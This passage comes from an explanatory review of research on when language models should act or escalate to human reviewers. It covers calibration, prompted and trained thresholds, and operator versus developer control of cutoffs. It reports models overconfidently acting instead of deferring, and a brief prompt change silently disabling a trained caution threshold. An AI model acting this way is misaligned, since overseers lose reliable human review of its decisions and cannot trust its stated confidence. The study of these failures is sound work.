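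None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but each works poorly for an operator who weighs errors and escalations differently. If an error is a loss of 4 and an escalation is a loss of 1, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Acting at 60% has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for escalating. Escalating at 85% has a loss of 1, compared with an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 for acting.

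If a model has a 60% chance of being right in half the cases and an 85% chance in the other half, acting on all of them gives an average loss of 1.1 per case, and escalating all of them gives 1.0. The right threshold would reduce the loss to 0.8. The first two figures are close, but the operator's loss comes from errors when the model always acts and from reviewers' time when it always escalates.

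### What the models assume about their accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy by removing the statement about reliability and measuring how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the statement, and with it had escalated 30% of the cases on which it was 80% accurate, they took 80% as the model's self-estimate. This assumes that removing the statement doesn't itself make a model more or less cautious.

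The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

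An operator can't correct such a model by moving its threshold. If GPT-5-mini aimed for 75%, an overestimate of 27 points would lead it to act on comments that it gets right only 48% of the time, and an underestimate of 38 points would lead it to escalate loans that it always gets right. Moving the threshold in either direction would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

A model's confidence didn't predict how readily it escalated either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, yet was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. An operator who relies on a model's own judgement therefore has to measure both its self-estimate and its escalation threshold.

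### Asking for a different threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, gave them more room to reason, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
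| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen was the only model for which stating costs had no effect by itself, though the paper's introduction makes this claim without limiting it to Qwen. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight, although the prompt stated both the cost ratio and the reliability of the evidence.

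Fine-tuning worked much better. It trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: find the accuracy in the prompt, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. The training covered three of the four datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then chose correctly in all but one case, even though the test included film ratings, which it had not trained on. In the case it got wrong, acting and escalating cost exactly the same.

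Without the statement about reliability, the share of correct decisions fell from 100% to about 84%, and even that figure overstates the model's performance. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Any accuracy in that range means acting at a cost ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and escalating at ratios of 8 or more, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. The threshold falls near the invented range only at a ratio of 4, where the model was right just 48% to 68% of the time.

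So the training taught the model to apply a threshold to a probability, but not to estimate the probability. If the prompt contains a reliable probability, a line of code can compare it with the threshold, and the model's ability to do so adds little.

### Thresholds in words when nobody supplies the probability

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) returned to their proposal to state the threshold in the question. They call the ability to respond correctly across different penalties "controllable abstention". Their case study used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that never answers.

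Models responded even less in other tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A penalty of 100 calls for a confidence threshold of 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern in 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions.

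Wang and colleagues then had software make the decision by applying the correct cutoff to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models when penalties were high. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so declining every question would still have been better. The software corrected only how the stated confidence was used, and that confidence was far too high.

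In Moon's own experiments, the prompt's wording affected abstention more than the stated threshold did. He asked 12 versions of four small open models trivia questions and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%. On average, the models abstained 5.5 percentage points less often, the opposite of what the instruction requires. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point.

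An operator can't tell from a jump in abstention to 91% alone whether the model was following the 75% threshold. Moon checks this by asking the same question at several thresholds. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. One of the 12 versions did so on 40% of questions.

He also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. These models had to choose immediately, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got good results from models that reasoned first, so the two findings are compatible.

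### Training a model to take instructions about its threshold

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that responds to a threshold in the prompt. An earlier method had failed to achieve this, and they traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm.

The algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong and two abstain. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer has a reward of −1 and abstaining has 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer has a reward of −9. The average is now −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the division removes the difference between the two targets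 and the results are again −1 and +1.

Without the division, the results are ±0.5 for the lower target and ±4.5 for the higher one, so the model can learn to behave differently for each. But the penalty, p/(1 − p) for a target p, grows without limit as p approaches 100%, and a few very large penalties can destabilise training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards by (1 − p)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This scales every reward for a given target by the same factor, so the best choice stays the same.

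A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across eight pooled sets of questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the average shortfall was 37 points, about what it would have been if the model's accuracy had not improved at all as the target rose. A model can learn to follow a threshold in general and still miss it badly on a type of question where it can't recognise its own errors.

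Trained thresholds can also be fragile. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts that stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at a 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. When trained on four thresholds instead of two, it mostly answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions that the two-threshold model answered at a 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%. The four-threshold model also went back to answering almost everything.

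A user who wanted shorter replies would have changed the threshold by accident, switching off the model's caution, and neither the developer nor the operator would have had any record of the change.

### Moving the cutoff of a separate rejector

Whether an operator can adjust a separate rejector depends on how the developer trained it. In joint training, the loss includes a penalty for deferring, which shapes both the predictor and the rejector. An operator could still apply a different cutoff to the rejector's score, but the predictor may have specialised in the cases that the old cutoff left to it.

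Suppose a hospital loses half its radiologists and adjusts the cutoff so that the system keeps more X-rays. Training may not have taught the classifier to read these additional X-rays well, because a radiologist was going to read them. Adapting the classifier requires retraining both it and the deferral policy. Hendrickx and colleagues note that, because of this retraining, plotting accuracy against the deferral rate in any detail can take too much computation, although an operator would want that curve before choosing a cutoff.

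Even when the acting model is frozen, an operator can't always change the penalty for deferring by adjusting a setting. Soen and colleagues point out that if the penalty is part of the rejector's training objective, a developer may in the worst case have to train a new rejector for every penalty value. This takes much less computation than joint retraining because the acting model stays the same.

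An operator can immediately change the cutoff on a post-hoc score that doesn't include costs. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) describes how to choose the cutoff for a system that either routes a support ticket or defers it to triage. For each set of costs, the researchers tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 on calibration data, along with routing every ticket and deferring every ticket. They kept the option with the lowest total cost and tested it once on new tickets. When the costs change, the operator only has to repeat the search.

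The mathematical guarantees may not hold if the threshold is changed. For instance, Soen and colleagues' consistency proof covers only one penalty for deferring and its corresponding threshold.

A new cutoff also has the intended effect only if the scores mean the same thing on the operator's cases as on the data used to calibrate them. Moon applied an external cutoff to the probability that each small model assigned to its own answer being true, after correcting those probabilities with labelled questions. Raising the cutoff reduced coverage as intended: the system answered 46% of questions at a 50% cutoff, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when he applied a correction from one trivia dataset to another with many obscure questions, the system answered 29% at the 75% cutoff and did worse than if it had never answered.

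Correcting the scores doesn't always take much data. When Moon corrected OLMo 3's scores using 100 labelled questions, the 75% cutoff did slightly worse than never answering, but with 200 it did slightly better. An operator with a harder task may need more.

A single cutoff may not suit a long task. Even in Shaikh's simple comparison of handing over at once and finishing alone, the cutoff changes from step to step. It falls as the task nears its end, because handing over then saves less computation, and it is higher when the expert is more reliable. An operator could instead set the weights given to errors, deferrals and computation, and let the software calculate the cutoff for each step.

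### The case for operator control

Operators know what errors cost them, and those costs vary widely. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of human review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and assumed that a review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error. The cost formula then gives a confidence threshold of 36%, so the system should keep some cases that it will probably get wrong. In the ticket study, a misrouted ticket costs five times as much as triage, which gives a threshold of 80%. If a developer trained either threshold into a model, the model would serve the other operator badly.

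A cutoff in software also makes mistakes easier to investigate. If a system logs that it acted on a score of 0.78 against a cutoff of 0.75, the operator can check whether cases scored at 0.78 are right about 78% of the time, and who chose 0.75. When a model acts without recording a score or cutoff, it takes an experiment like DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's to tell whether its estimate was inflated or its threshold was low.

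Model updates are another reason for operators to keep control. On those measurements, replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the system's threshold from 91% to 53%, even if the operator changed no prompts or settings. An external cutoff would stay the same. The operator would still have to recheck the scores, because the new model's might run higher or lower than the old one's, but that needs only a sample of cases with known answers.

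### The case for trained-in behaviour

Operator control works only if the operator uses it well. Some operators never set a cutoff, and others save on reviewers by setting it too low. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, which may be sensible for some users and careless for others. A hostile operator would turn off the checks that protect other people. By contrast, behaviour trained into the model's weights comes with the model wherever someone deploys it.

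Even a careful operator may leave out costs that fall on others when setting the cutoff. When a moderation system wrongly leaves a threat online, the company may lose little even if the person threatened suffers a great deal. A cutoff based on the company's costs would be too low for society as a whole. Developers have commercial interests too, but one that supplies thousands of operators has more reason to worry about rare, severe harms that any one operator might ignore.

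A confidence cutoff also can't cover every reason to stop. Suppose an agent closing dormant accounts finds that one belongs to somebody who has just died and whose family is asking for the records. The agent may be 99% sure that the account meets the definition of dormant, so the cutoff wouldn't detect the problem and would let it go ahead. A model with good general training might recognise that the instructions were not written for this case. The AgentAbstain results give some reason to doubt that it would, since models on average correctly handled only 59% of the tasks where they should have stopped.

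Some evidence suggests that training can also beat an external cutoff on ordinary questions. Moon notes that in *Honesty over Accuracy*, models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. An operator with a single, stable and very high penalty for errors might prefer such a model, but would have to retrain it whenever that penalty changed.

### A developer's floor and an operator's range

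The two sides can share control. The developer sets a minimum level of caution, and the operator chooses any level at or above it:

threshold in use = the higher of the developer's floor and the operator's threshold

With a floor of 60%, the ticket system would keep its threshold of 80%, but the moderation system's would rise from 36% to 60%. If the moderation system has a 50% chance of judging a comment correctly, acting leads to 0.50 errors on average, while its operator counts a review as equivalent to 0.64 errors. The floor would require the review anyway, leaving the operator worse off by the equivalent of 0.14 errors. This is justified only if the operator's figures leave out at least that much harm to other people.

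OpenAI uses a similar structure for its models' behaviour in general. Its *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules as well as defaults that users or developers can override. "Developers" here means businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, many of which would be operators in the sense used above. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the aim is to let them customise behaviour within boundaries set by OpenAI's rules. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should follow when instructions conflict. The same framework covers agents that must fill in missing details while limiting side effects in the real world.

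These rules describe behaviour and don't set a minimum probability. That is probably sensible, because a rule such as "never delete backups without approval" doesn't depend on calibration. A floor of 60% would protect people equally only if a score of 60% meant the same thing in every deployment, and Moon's results show that its meaning may differ even between two sets of trivia questions.

If the floor exists only in the model's training, an unusual prompt may get around it, as the request for short replies did in Moon's experiment. Software outside the model can enforce a floor more reliably, but only for actions the developer could list in advance, and only while the developer controls the software. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove that software. OpenAI calls the Model Spec just one component of its safety strategy, because model behaviour alone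 can't mitigate every risk.
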